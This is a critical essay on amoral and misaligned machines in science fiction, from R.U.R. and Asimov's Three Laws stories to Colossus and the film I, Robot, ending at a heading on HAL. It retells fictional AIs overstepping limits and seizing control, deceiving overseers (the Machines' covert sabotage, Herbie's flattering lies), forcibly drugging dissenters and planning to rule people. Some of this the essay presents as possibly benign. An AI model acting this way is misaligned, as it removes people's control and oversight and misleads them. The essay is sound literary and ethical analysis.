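# Rational machines and moral failure in science fiction

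## What is the rational machine without morals, and where did the figure come from?

The rational machine without morals is a stock figure of science fiction, a robot or computer that reasons at least as well as any human but does things that a decent person would refuse to do. It appears in the magazine stories of the 1940s, in films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and in present-day arguments about real artificial intelligence, but writers have never agreed on what is wrong with it.

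An exchange in Isaac Asimov's robot stories illustrates the rational machine without morals. A man tells a robot that some laws are bad and that enforcing them is unjust. The robot answers that an unjust law is a contradiction in terms. The man then appeals to mercy and forgiveness as higher than justice, and the robot replies that it is "not acquainted with those words". Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats this as a cultural gap between robots and people. It helps to distinguish between reasoning well, knowing what is right, and caring about what is right, which stories often conflate.

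The robot's reasoning is valid, since no law can be unjust if "just" means only "what the law lays down". But unlike the man, it doesn't know that there are standards for judging a law. The exchange leaves open whether the robot would care about those standards if it knew them. Somebody could quickly teach it the meaning of "mercy", and it might then always use the word correctly without feeling any pull towards sparing anyone, just as plenty of people know that they are doing wrong and do not mind.

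For most of these machines, reasoning well means instrumental rationality, which is skill at choosing effective means to a goal, whatever the goal is. A burglar who chooses the right window has it. He opens the window to get the silver and takes the silver to get money, and somewhere this chain ends in a final goal, something he pursues for its own sake. Skill at choosing means does not obviously guarantee that the final goal is good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis turns this thought into a general claim about intelligence, which other philosophers dispute.

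An amoral agent gives moral considerations no weight, while an immoral agent acts against them. Some machines presented as evil on film posters are therefore better described as amoral. Alignment, a term from AI research, is the degree to which an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers or users intend, or what is right. These two standards can conflict, as when a robot soldier obeys its commander's order to shoot civilians.

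The machines in these stories cause harm in several main ways. Some apply rules literally, and a rule that looked sound to its author gives a terrible result in a case the author did not foresee. The standard example is Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), whose robots obey the Three Laws of Robotics (protect people, obey people, preserve yourself, in that order). Others pursue a goal without limit, as in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), where the goal sounds kind and nobody has given the machines a reason to stop. In Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), the androids cause harm because they lack feeling. They understand suffering, but it does not move them.

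The last type is reasoned rejection of human morality, in which the machine examines what people believe about right and wrong and concludes that they are mistaken. In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, for example, a supercomputer stops helping humans win wars because it considers war illogical, according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence in fiction*. This is hard to classify as moral failure, since many readers will think the computer's objection is reasonable.

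### Before the robot

Stories about artificial servants are very old. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) begins with the *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus has golden handmaidens with understanding in their hearts, and then turns to Talos, a bronze giant that throws boulders at invaders of Crete. According to the paper, the Greeks mostly had simple hopes for such machines, as servants who always obey and soldiers who never tire. Suspicion came later, in medieval tales of talking bronze heads and in the story of the golem of Prague, a clay figure that Clarke describes as a useful but destructive ally.

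Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) gave artificial beings what Clarke calls an aura of ill fate, and Sidney Perkowitz (2004), in *Digital People*, ranks its creature as the most powerful symbol among them. But the creature is emotional rather than cold, and if anything feels too much. It reads, longs for company, pleads with its maker for a mate, and turns to murder after everybody has driven it away.

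Samuel Butler came nearer to the modern figure in *Erewhon* (1872), a satire about a country that destroyed its machines after a scholar argued that they were evolving faster than people and would eventually rule them. The machines in this argument need no malice and hardly any mind, because people hand over power by coming to depend on them. Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" (1899) has a more recognisable thinking machine, a chess-playing automaton that kills its inventor. It had a famous forerunner in the Mechanical Turk of 1770, a supposed chess machine with a man hidden inside. Chess is about as pure a display of reasoning as a writer could choose, but Bierce's automaton reacts emotionally to losing, trembling before it attacks.

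The creature suffers, Butler's machines want nothing, and Bierce's machine has a temper. The figure's coldness seems to come partly from the habit of comparing people to machines. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Prove You're Not a Robot* points to a Joseph Conrad novel, published thirteen years before the word "robot" appeared, that uses the image of an automaton to convey a political revolutionary's moral emptiness.

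### Why Čapek's robots revolt

The word "robot" comes from a Czech play of 1920, which reached English readers as Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923). Cave and Dihal also credit the play with launching the most potent of all fears about AI, that machines will rebel and destroy their creators. Short summaries of the play tend to leave out why the robots rebel. Clarke, for example, writes that they "eventually" do so but gives no reason. Their motive helps date the figure, because if they revolt out of cold logic, the rational machine without morals is as old as the robot.

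In the first act of *R.U.R.*, the robots are cold. Domin, who manages the factory, explains that the engineer young Rossum removed every human trait that did not help with work, which left a hugely intelligent worker with no soul. A visitor, Helena Glory, refuses to believe that the typist Sulla is a robot, so Domin offers to have Sulla cut open. Sulla says she would allow it. Marius, the robot who would take her to the dissecting room, cannot tell whether he would be sorry for her. When Helena protests that robots are so intelligent, the head of their training agrees but says they are nothing else.

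These robots obey rather than revolt. At most, one occasionally throws down its tools and gnashes its teeth, a fault the managers call robot's cramp, and they send that robot to the stamping mill. By the second act, set ten years later, governments have bought robots as soldiers, and an old newspaper reports that they have killed over seven hundred thousand citizens in occupied territory. Helena assumes they were following their commander's orders. The play therefore has amoral machines responsible for an atrocity before any uprising reaches the island.

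The physiologist Dr. Gall gave Radius, the rebels' leader, a better brain than the other robots. Radius smashes statues, shows Helena that he hates people, and announces that he wants to be master over them. Gall pricks him with a needle, threatens him with the stamping mill, listens to his heart, and finds him sweating with fear. He concludes that Radius is hardly a robot any longer. In the third act, with the house surrounded, Gall confesses that he began altering the robots' "irritability" three years earlier. Helena had begged him to give them souls, hoping that they could not hate if they were a little more human. Gall thinks his changes explain the revolt, because the robots have stopped being machines and now hate people.

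Busman, the firm's business manager, is not persuaded that Gall's alterations caused the revolt, because Gall altered only a few hundred robots, about one in every million. Busman blames the total number of robots, which demand had driven up year after year. He is right that a few hundred robots could not have conquered the world alone, but the total explains only how a revolt could succeed, not why any robot would want one. The synopsis printed with the English edition combines the two accounts by making the altered robots the ringleaders.

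There is also some evidence for cold logic. The robots' manifesto calls man a parasite, claims that robots are stronger and more intelligent, and orders them to spare the factories and mines and then go back to work. It reads like a ruthless argument. But in the epilogue, when the last living man asks why they killed everybody, Radius instead describes killing as something he learned from people: "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings. Read history."

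Kamila Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, counts the robots' cramp, their new irritability and the pain nerves that Gall fitted for industrial reasons among the causes of the revolt. She gives more weight to scenes in which robots become self-conscious by facing death. In her reading, Radius craves recognition as a lord, a desire unlike a machine's. She also warns that the 1923 English translation cut a second robot leader, Damon, and gave some of his lines to Radius, so Radius in that version is partly a composite of the two.

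In *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*, a 1935 newspaper column published in English in 1996, Čapek protested that his robots were products of chemistry, not sheet metal. He rejected with horror the idea that life, love or rebellion could ever awaken in cogwheels. His own rebels, he wrote, were "striving for a soul". This later account doesn't settle how to read the play, but on this point it agrees with most of what happens on stage.

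In *R.U.R.*, then, the machines revolt only once they can feel, and the cold ones obey. The machine that turns on people while remaining a machine came soon afterwards, since the column complains about a new Moscow film in which mechanical robots trample the world. Michael Szollosy, in *Living machines in our cultural imagination*, traces the demonising of robots to two-hundred-year-old fears about the Enlightenment and industrialisation. The fear may well be that old, but the figure that now expresses it is much younger.

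### The Frankenstein complex

Asimov began his robot stories around 1940 because he was bored with plots about robots rebelling. In a passage that Clarke quotes, Asimov recalls that the magazines of his youth, influenced by Frankenstein and Rossum, published only one kind of robot story, in which the robots destroyed their maker. He called the fear behind these stories, that an artificial being will turn on its maker, the Frankenstein complex.

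He had two complaints about it. First, Asimov accepted that knowledge has its dangers but did not see why the response should be to retreat from it. Second, he argued that people who make dangerous things also make them safer, as when they put hilts on knives, banisters on stairs, and safety valves on pressure cookers. He saw a robot as another artifact, and making one as no more a sacrilege than making a knife. His own robots, he wrote, were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". The first talking robot in *I, Robot* is accordingly clumsy and smells of machine oil, and its manufacturer intends it for the mines on Mercury. The safeguard is the Three Laws, which the manufacturer builds into every robot's brain.

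Clarke points out that Asimov was not the first to write about a robot that meant no harm. The first of Eando Binder's stories about a robot named Adam Link appeared in 1939 and was called "I, Robot". According to Robohub's *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022), Asimov's publisher reused the title against his wishes.

The jibe about blasphemers is also unfair to Čapek. *R.U.R.* does have a blasphemer, old Rossum, who wanted to prove that God was unnecessary, but he never made a robot that anyone could sell. The robots on the market are engineered products. They come from his nephew, an engineer who compared building a worker to building a petrol engine, and from a company with shareholders and a price list. The company never built in any protection for the public. Gall's pain nerves are a kind of safety device, but their purpose is to stop robots from damaging themselves.

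Asimov's real innovation was to make safety part of the robot's specification. A story can then treat the harm a robot does as a product defect, and its characters can look for the cause in the design. The robot can go wrong without hatred or a soul. However, a safety feature only guards against the dangers its designer anticipated.

### Four hopes and four fears

The widest attempt to map such stories is Cave and Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), a survey of 300 works, some fictional and some not. It sorts them into four hopes, each with a fear attached:

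| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

Control connects each hope with its fear. *R.U.R.* covers two of the rows. In one, Domin promises a world without labour, but human births stop because nobody needs people any more. In the other, governments buy robot armies, which turn on them.

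The rational machine without morals fits best under uprising, but only loosely. In their earlier article, Cave and Dihal explain robot revolts by arguing that people want beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". Dihal makes a related point in the description of a Cambridge lecture, which says that the qualities machines would need to fulfil human hopes would also let them choose not to. This explains Radius very well, but not a machine that applies its rules literally or pursues its goal without limit. Such a machine has not chosen against anybody. It is still doing what its makers told it to do, even though they have lost control of it. A lack of feeling is not in itself an uprising either. Čapek's robot soldiers, who kill citizens on command, give their buyers exactly the dominance they paid for. Reasoned rejection fits the uprising label best, although even there Lem's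 supercomputer only stops cooperating.

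## How do Asimov's robots go wrong while obeying their laws?

The First Law forbids a robot to injure a person or to stand by while a person comes to harm. The Second Law makes it obey people, unless an order would break the First. The Third Law makes it protect itself, unless doing so would break either of the other two. Asimov (1942) first stated all three together in *Runaround*. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, he credited his editor, John W. Campbell, with formulating them, but Campbell thought they were already implicit in Asimov's earlier robot stories.

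As written, the laws form a strict ranking in which a person's safety always comes before an order, and an order always comes before self-protection. In "Runaround", however, each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, a kind of pressure to act, and the robot follows the stronger pressure. These pressures normally reproduce the ranking, but they vary with circumstances. A firm order pushes harder than a casual one, and a deadly place repels a robot more than a slightly risky one. Clarke finds similar variation in the later novels, where robots on some planets have a stronger Third Law than robots on Earth, and where harm that a robot does generally counts for more than harm it allows. So when a higher law applies weakly and a lower one applies strongly, the higher law does not always prevail.

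### Are these robots amoral?

"Amoral" doesn't fit Asimov's robots very well, because they give one moral consideration, people's safety, more weight than anything else. Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist in many of the stories, goes further and calls robots "essentially decent".

Calvin says this in "Evidence" (1946), in which a political opponent accuses Stephen Byerley, a candidate for public office, of being a robot. She points out that Byerley's behavior can't prove the charge. People expect a good man not to hurt others, to follow instructions from those with proper authority, and to look after himself, and the Three Laws require much the same. If Byerley keeps the laws, he may be a robot or just a very good man. Only breaking one would settle the matter, by showing that he is human. Byerley then punches a heckler in front of a crowd, which seems to show just that, until Calvin remarks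 that a robot could safely hit another robot disguised as a man. Clarke treats Byerley as a robot, but the story never proves it.

A robot and a good man might act alike without being good in the same way. A good man can hurt people and chooses not to, whereas the robots' circuits physically prevent them from knowingly breaking the laws. In *Asimov's “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics*, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argues that if a designer merely builds limits into a machine, the ethics belongs to the designer, but a machine that can apply a principle to a new dilemma is itself reasoning about ethics. She adds that to be held responsible, the machine would also have to intend the act and, in some sense, be able to do otherwise.

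The robots vary by this test. The old robots in "Runaround" refuse to walk outside without a human rider because their makers wanted to reassure the public, and nobody would call that a scruple. In Asimov's first robot story, by contrast, Robbie snatches a little girl out of the path of a tractor so abruptly that he knocks the breath out of her, because he judges that this harms her less than the tractor would. "Decent" seems a fair word for a robot like Robbie's motives. He cares about people at least in the sense that danger to them moves him more than anything else does. But he can't ask whether the First Law is a good law, or set it aside when it isn't.

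### The robot that ran in circles

"Runaround" begins twelve hours after two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, arrive on Mercury. The photocell banks that protect their station from the sun are failing, and the men will die unless they get selenium for the repair. Donovan has told Speedy, a new and very expensive robot, to go and get some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not come back, and his radio signal shows that he has circled the pool four times in two hours. When the men ride out to find him, he recites Gilbert and Sullivan to them and runs off.

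Powell works out what has happened. The manufacturer strengthened Speedy's Third Law because he cost as much as a battleship. Donovan thought the errand was routine and gave the order without emphasis, so the pressure from the Second Law is weak. The pool is also dangerous, probably because of volcanic carbon monoxide, which would corrode a robot's iron body. The danger increases as Speedy approaches, until at some distance the push away from the pool equals the pull towards it. Powell guesses that the deadlock also disables half of Speedy's brain, which would explain why he seems drunk.

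Asimov gives no figures, but some invented ones show how the deadlock works. Let the order pull Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength S, and let the danger push him away with a strength of D/r², where r is his distance in metres from the middle of the pool and D measures how strongly his Third Law responds to the gas. He stops getting closer where the two are equal:

S = D/r², so r = √(D/S)

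With S = 1 and D = 10,000, this gives a distance of 100 metres. At 200 metres the push is only 0.25, so the order draws him in, while at 50 metres it is 4, so the danger drives him out. Wherever he starts, he ends up 100 metres from the middle of the pool. No point on that circle suits him better than any other, so he can run round it for ever.

Now suppose that the edge of the pool is 15 metres from its middle.

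| Situation | S | D | Where Speedy settles | Does he reach the selenium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual order, strengthened Third Law | 1 | 10,000 | 100 metres | No |
| Firm order, strengthened Third Law | 100 | 10,000 | 10 metres | Yes |
| Casual order, ordinary Third Law | 1 | 100 | 10 metres | Yes |

Speedy's failure resulted from two sensible decisions. The company strengthened his drive to protect himself because he was costly, and Donovan gave his order casually because he saw no need to stress it. Changing either decision would have got the men their selenium. A strict ranking of the laws would also have prevented the deadlock, because any order, however casual, would have sent Speedy straight into the gas. But it would also let anyone destroy a robot worth as much as a battleship with a careless remark, which is presumably why the company didn't want one.

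The engineers first try to drive Speedy out of his circle by increasing the danger. Oxalic acid gives off carbon monoxide when heated, so they have their robots throw jars of it behind him. In the invented numbers, this raises D. If D were 40,000, he would settle 200 metres out. Speedy does run towards the men, but he goes back once the gas drifts away. Powell realises that even seven tons of acid would not have been enough, because adding danger only moves the point of balance.

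Clarke compares Speedy to Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical puzzle who starves because it can't choose between two equally good piles of hay. He suggests that such a robot should either choose at random or move a short way in any direction and think again. Moving a little might well save the donkey, since a step towards one pile makes that pile more attractive. It wouldn't help Speedy, because if he stepped in to 90 metres, the push would rise to about 1.23 and send him back out. He would have to choose at random and then stick to the choice, as advanced robots do in Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn* (1983).

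Powell finally succeeds by using the First Law. He walks out into the sunlight, past the point from which he could get back alive, and calls for help. If his danger pulls Speedy towards him with a strength of 1,000, a pull of 1 from the order and a push of 1 from the gas make no difference. The old robot that Powell rode out on responds first, coming to save him without a rider and ignoring his order to stop. Then Speedy recovers and carries Powell into the shade. Donovan sends Speedy to a different pool, this time with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and he returns in 42 minutes.

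The men were going to die without selenium from the start, yet the First Law did not send Speedy into the pool. Donovan never mentioned the danger when he gave the order, although a retelling in The Conversation has the men tell Speedy that they will die if he doesn't fetch the selenium. The First Law had no visible effect on Speedy until Powell was overheating in front of him. Apparently, the law does not prevent a robot from allowing harm it hasn't noticed.

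### What the robot believes

In "Reason" (1941), Powell and Donovan assemble a robot called Cutie to run a space station that beams solar energy to the planets. Cutie does not believe that they made him. He assumes that no being can create something superior to itself, and since he is plainly superior to them, his conclusion follows from that assumption. He decides that the station's energy converter created him, builds a religion around it, and denies that there are any planets at the far end of the beam.

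This alarms the engineers because a solar storm is coming, and if the beam wanders, it will burn inhabited land. A robot who thinks the inhabitants are a myth seems the worst choice to hold it steady. Cutie shuts the men out of the control room and keeps the beam perfectly on target. They leave him in charge because, according to a summary by the reference publisher EBSCO, his religion makes his work even more reliable.

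Powell's explanation, which Clarke quotes in part, is that Cutie is obeying the First Law whether he knows it or not. Cutie thinks he can control the beam better than any human, so he has to keep humans away from it. It's hard to see how this could be the full explanation, because Cutie believes the people in danger do not exist. Luck may be a better explanation, since Cutie's religion happens to require exactly the dial readings that the job requires. If it had required different readings, Cutie could have reasoned just as well and burned a city.

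The robots in *The Naked Sun* (1957) help to kill people without holding any such strange beliefs. Clarke describes a method in which the murderer tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve the milk. Neither robot knows that it is handling poison. The HRI Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021) quotes another example from the novel, in which one robot unknowingly poisons an arrow and a second robot hands it to a boy.

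The novel's detective, Elijah Baley, accuses the roboticists of fraud for leaving the word "knowingly" out of the First Law. A robot will not knowingly harm a person or knowingly let one come to harm, but a murderer can still use robots to kill by dividing the work into steps that each look innocent. Baley also imagines an unmanned warship with a robot brain. If its builders never told it that other ships carry people, it might assume that they are all unmanned too, and destroy them without breaking any of its laws.

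If the roboticists took "knowingly" out again, robots would have to foresee everything, which people can't do either. Nobody would charge a waiter with murder for carrying the glass, but a waiter might wonder about the smell, or about why a guest had asked for something so odd. Asimov's robots lack this ordinary suspicion, which makes people ask what an instruction is for. His characters call robots "logical but not reasonable", and in the same novel household robots clear up the scene of a murder, removing important evidence, because nobody thought to order them not to.

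### The wording of the First Law

Asimov based other plots on the meaning of a single expression in the First Law, beginning with "harm". In "Liar!" (1941), a manufacturing accident leaves the robot Herbie able to read minds. He sees that the truth would hurt people's feelings, which the First Law seems to forbid, so he tells them what they want to hear. He assures Calvin that the colleague she loves loves her too, and he tells an ambitious mathematician that his boss has resigned. Both soon find out the truth and are worse off than if Herbie had kept quiet. Calvin takes revenge by giving him a problem in which both answering and refusing to answer will hurt people, and his brain breaks down permanently.

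Herbie is, if anything, more sensitive to harm than his makers expected. His mistake is to count the hurt he can see now but not the greater hurt that will follow. Restricting "harm" to bodily injury would stop the lies, but it would also let robots torment people with words. Even bodily injury is not a simple matter. The Conversation gives the example of an old person who wants to go for a steep walk and would rather risk a fall than live under constant supervision. A care robot that respected this choice would break the First Law. The robot therefore has to know when people are entitled to risk harm, as well as what harm is.

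"Little Lost Robot" (1947) depends on the First Law's clause about inaction. Some researchers have to work in gamma radiation, which is harmless to them if the exposure is brief. Robots with the full First Law keep rushing in to rescue them, and the radiation ruins the robots' brains. Officials therefore obtain a few robots whose First Law forbids them to injure people but does not require them to prevent injuries, which appalls Calvin. Clarke explains that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above somebody's head without counting this as harm, because it would know it was quick enough to catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, the law would not require the robot to catch it.

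Then a worker loses his temper with one of the altered robots and tells it to get lost, and it hides among dozens of identical-looking robots that have the full law. The literal obedience is a joke, but the officials' original problem was serious. A robot that must prevent all harm is useless wherever people accept small risks for good reasons, but one with no duty to prevent harm is dangerous anywhere. The researchers needed a robot that could tell a small risk from a large one, and they couldn't get that by editing the clause about preventing harm.

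In "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), robots follow the laws but redefine "human being". The problem begins with whether the Second Law requires a robot to obey a child, a criminal, or a well-meaning person who doesn't know what the order will lead to. Two advanced robots, George Nine and George Ten, conclude that a robot should obey those whose mind, character and knowledge make them fit to give the order. They also decide to disregard shape and form in judging who is human. Each then decides that the other is the fittest human being he knows of. At the end of the story they lie in storage, waiting for the day when robots like them will rule over people of flesh and blood. Asimov had started writing about robots to get away from the Frankenstein plot, but in this story he derives that plot from his own laws.

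The Georges reach a bad conclusion from reasonable premises. A robot shouldn't have to take orders from a toddler, and shape and colour are bad reasons for denying that somebody is human. The Georges go wrong when they use the test for who may give orders to decide who is human. The First Law protects only humans, so a robot using this test wouldn't have to protect a toddler, though it should.

Other makers deliberately narrow the definition of "human". The defence analyst Peter W. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, recalls an Asimov story in which robots accept only one group of people as human, and so carry out genocide while following their laws. A character in *Robots and Empire* (1985), the novel that introduces the Zeroth Law, recognises that the laws, even the First, "might be whatever those who design robots define them to be".

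### Would better laws help?

Clarke analysed the failures in these stories and concluded that nobody can reliably control robots by devising and applying a set of rules. Part of his argument is that a robot may interpret an order differently from the person who gave it. In "Risk" (1955), a robot is told to pull a bar towards itself firmly. "Firmly" means something different to a machine much stronger than a man, so the robot bends the bar and wrecks a hyperspace experiment. The rest of his argument is that robots must use judgement, because the laws forbid harm without specifying how to compare one harm with another. A robot may have to weigh a likely small injury to one person against an unlikely serious injury to another, or decide what to do when somebody threatens to kill himself unless the robot hurts a third person.

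Clarke tries to prevent these failures by adding laws. Some are rules that Asimov's plots seem to take for granted, for example that a robot may not act unless the laws govern its actions, and that it may not help build a robot free of them. His list has seven laws, and he doubts that even these would be enough. Each added law gives a robot more words to interpret and creates more chances for two laws to conflict.

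The usual reply is that Asimov meant the laws as a device for producing plots, never as engineering. He said as much himself in a passage that Clarke quotes, where he is relieved that he could always "think up a new angle out of the 61 words". The HRI Podcast also argues that he knew the limits of his laws and used them. This clears Asimov of being naive, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to put the laws into a real machine, and Singer uses it as an argument against doing so.

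The reply also weakens Clarke's conclusion a little. He writes that the stories taken together "disprove" the idea that rules can control robots, but an author who needs a plot for every story will write only about the times when something goes wrong. One fictional failure is enough to show that the laws as written don't guarantee safety, provided that the failure really follows from them. It cannot show how often the laws would fail, or that no other rules could do better. For those claims Clarke has to rely on his points about language and judgement, which don't depend on Asimov's stories.

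Anderson objects to the laws on moral grounds, so her argument would stand even if they worked perfectly. Her example is Andrew, the robot hero of "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), who carves wood, earns money and wins his freedom in court. On his way to the library, Andrew meets some bullies who order him to undress and then to take himself apart. The Second Law makes him obey, and he cannot fight back because he might hurt them and break the First Law. He is in danger until a human friend arrives and saves him.

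Anderson argues that the laws are unacceptable whether or not robots matter morally. If a robot is like Andrew, who seems to enjoy things, is aware of himself and wants to be free, then laws that make it the servant of any passer-by treat it as a slave. For the case where robots do not matter morally, she draws on Immanuel Kant's view that people have no direct duties to animals but should still treat them kindly, because cruelty to animals hardens people towards each other. This reasoning applies more strongly the more a robot resembles a person.

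The first half of this argument is persuasive if anyone ever builds a robot like Andrew, although Anderson admits that it would be very difficult to establish that someone had. The second half rests on a claim about human psychology. Her evidence from the story is that the bullies go on to insult Andrew's rescuer, but they may have done so because he interrupted them. Even if she is right about the bullies, it does not follow that the robot's laws need changing, because governments could ban the mistreatment of robots as they have banned cruelty to dogs.

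She also claims that Asimov rejected his own laws in this story, and repeats the claim in *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (2011). He certainly wanted readers to side with Andrew. But in 1981, five years after the story, he wrote that the Three Laws were the only way for rational human beings to deal with robots, so he can hardly have given them up altogether.

The engineers Robin Murphy and David Woods think Asimov's laws address the wrong party. In a 2009 critique, reported in Moral Machines' *Beyond Asimov* (2009), they call the laws "robot-centric" because they leave most of the work of keeping people safe to the robot. In practice a robot is a product, and when it hurts somebody the courts will look to its owner or manufacturer. Murphy, who works on rescue robots, complains in CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009) about a researcher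 who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it avoided people. The robot was built to avoid heat sources, and it avoided people because they are warm.

Asimov's plots support Murphy and Woods better than one might expect. The company strengthened Speedy's Third Law and Donovan gave the order badly, and Powell tells Donovan afterwards that it wasn't Speedy's fault. Officials asked for the weakened First Law in "Little Lost Robot", and a human planned the poisonings in *The Naked Sun*. Herbie is a harder case because his telepathy was an accident, but his makers chose to keep him running and ask him questions.

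Murphy and Woods propose three alternative laws. The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people in a way that suits their roles. The third gives it enough independence to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly. The second law separates the right to give orders from the question of who is human, so it would have let Andrew ignore the bullies and would also have helped the Georges' makers. *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) objects that the new laws, like Asimov's, assume that a robot can make moral decisions, when those decisions depend on people and machines together. This objection seems fair to the second law, since a robot would need considerable judgement to work out what each person's role entitles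 them to, but it doesn't apply to the first, which gives the robot nothing to decide.

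## Why do fictional machines do harm in pursuit of the goals they were given?

Speedy stalled because his laws were weighted wrongly for the errand, and Herbie lied because he counted only the hurt he could see. Other fictional machines would do harm even without such mistakes, because their makers gave them a goal that covers only part of what people care about. In many of these stories, that goal is to keep people safe.

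### Machines that protect people

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), an inventor named Sledge builds robots called humanoids after his discoveries have led to a war that ruined his planet. Their Prime Directive is to serve and obey, and guard men from harm. The humanoids take over everybody's work and then forbid whatever might hurt someone, such as driving a car or using sharp tools. They give drugs or brain surgery to people who are unhappy about this. Sledge tries to destroy them and fails. After they operate on him, he wakes up contented and no longer believes that he invented them. Underhill, the salesman who is the story's main character, sees this and hurriedly assures the humanoids that he is perfectly happy.

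The Prime Directive of Williamson's humanoids mentions harm but not freedom or having something worth doing. It also requires obedience, but guarding people takes priority whenever the two conflict, just as Asimov's First Law overrides his Second. A humanoid that won't let a man drive is arguably more faithful to the First Law's ban on allowing harm through inaction than most of Asimov's robots are. Williamson clearly intends the result as a disaster, even though people have never been safer.

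Asimov took a kinder view of a similar arrangement in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which great computers called the Machines run the world economy. Stephen Byerley, who now heads the world government, notices small errors, including a surplus of steel and a canal that is behind schedule. He suspects that an anti-Machine movement is ignoring the Machines' instructions. Susan Calvin works out that the Machines expect this disobedience and are making the errors on purpose, because each one deprives an opponent of a job or some influence. They have stretched the First Law from protecting a human being to protecting humanity. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, they technically violate the original law, but only for "very small values" of harm.

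This goal leaves out people's say in their own future. When Byerley objects, Calvin replies that people never had a say, because they were always at the mercy of economic and social forces they did not understand. He finds the situation horrible, she thinks it may be wonderful, and Asimov gives her the last word. Her reply is weaker than Asimov seems to have thought, because people can study economic slumps and try to prevent the next one, but they can't do the same with Machines that won't explain themselves and that quietly remove anyone who objects.

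In Robert Sheckley's *Watchbird* (1953), the American government commissions thousands of flying machines to prevent murder, a goal that hardly anyone would dispute. The machines recognise a murderer by his brain waves and glands, but some murderers, such as a hired killer who feels nothing about his work, don't give these signs. Experts estimate that watchbirds that relied on these signs would stop only seventy per cent of murders, so the manufacturers add circuits that let the birds discover new signs and share them. The birds start with a definition of murder as violence by which one living organism stops the functions of another.

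Violent crime falls by half, then by half again. Then a watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker. Others stop an execution and drive a surgeon away from his patient, who dies. As their definition of a living organism widens, they protect fish, flies, running cars and finally the Earth itself, which farmers may no longer plough. Famine follows, but the watchbirds ignore it because they count only what people do, not what they fail to do. The wider definition also makes murders appear to soar, so the birds infer that mild shocks are not working and begin to shock people to death.

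The engineer Macintyre decides that they should have told the watchbirds that some things that look like murder are not. His employer, Gelsen, answers that they would first have to know exactly what murder is, and that if they knew, they wouldn't need watchbirds. He is surely wrong that they wouldn't need them, since knowing what murder is does not supply enough police to prevent it. His first point is harder to answer, because a list of exceptions for butchers, surgeons and anglers would work only for the cases somebody had thought of. At the end of Sheckley's story, the manufacturers rush out armoured Hawks to hunt the watchbirds, again without any restricting circuits, and a Hawk discovers that there are other living things to kill.

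In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer built to prevent war, and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can interfere with it. The computer, Colossus, finds a Soviet counterpart and links up with it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles to get it restored, and in the film one of these destroys a Soviet town. Colossus then takes control of the world and threatens to kill anyone who resists. It points out that it has prevented war, as it was built to do. Nobody told it that people also wanted to govern themselves, or that a death matters even when it isn't part of a war. Colossus promises to end famine and disease, and predicts that its designer, Forbin, will come to love it, to which Forbin answers "never". Both book and film present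 the takeover as a defeat, though nothing in either suggests that Colossus is lying about ending famine.

Asimov returned to the Machines' reasoning in *Robots and Empire* (1985) and made it explicit as the Zeroth Law, which ranks above the other three and forbids a robot to harm humanity or, by inaction, to let humanity come to harm. Roger Clarke quotes an earlier principle from "Evidence", that a robot may not judge whether a human being deserves death and must spare him whether he is "variety skunk or variety angel". The Zeroth Law overrides this principle by allowing a robot to sacrifice one person for everybody else's sake. In the novel, a villain plans to make the Earth's crust radioactive, and the robot Giskard lets a slow version of the plan go ahead because he believes people need a reason to leave Earth and settle the galaxy. The law requires him to consider what is good for humanity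 but not what the people of Earth want, and he doesn't ask them. He can't be sure he has judged rightly, and the doubt destroys his brain. Asimov still presents him as a tragic hero, and in the later novels humanity does spread across the galaxy.

The film *I, Robot* (2004) gives almost the same argument to a villain. VIKI, the robot manufacturer's central computer, starts from the Three Laws. She observes that people wage wars and poison their planet, and concludes that robots must protect them from themselves. Her robots confine people to their homes and attack those who resist. She is willing to sacrifice some lives and everyone's freedom so that the species survives. Sonny, a robot who can disobey the laws, understands her logic but finds it too heartless, and helps destroy her.

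An earlier scene in the film shows the same fault on a small scale. Detective Spooner hates robots because one pulled him out of a sinking car and left a twelve-year-old girl to drown in another. It had calculated that he had a 45 per cent chance of survival and she had 11 per cent. If the goal is to save as many people as possible, the robot chose correctly. But Spooner was shouting at it to save the girl, and its calculation ignored his willingness to give up his own chance.

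VIKI and Asimov's Machines reason in the same way, yet VIKI is a catastrophe and the Machines are perhaps wonderful. The obvious difference is violence, since VIKI has an army, whereas under the Machines a few people lose their jobs. A reader who objects only to violence can accept the Machines, but they still take control away from humans, because nobody can vote them out of office either. The objection to losing control seems stronger, since the Machines' gentleness depends on their own estimate of what would harm humanity, which no human can check.

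### Why HAL kills the crew

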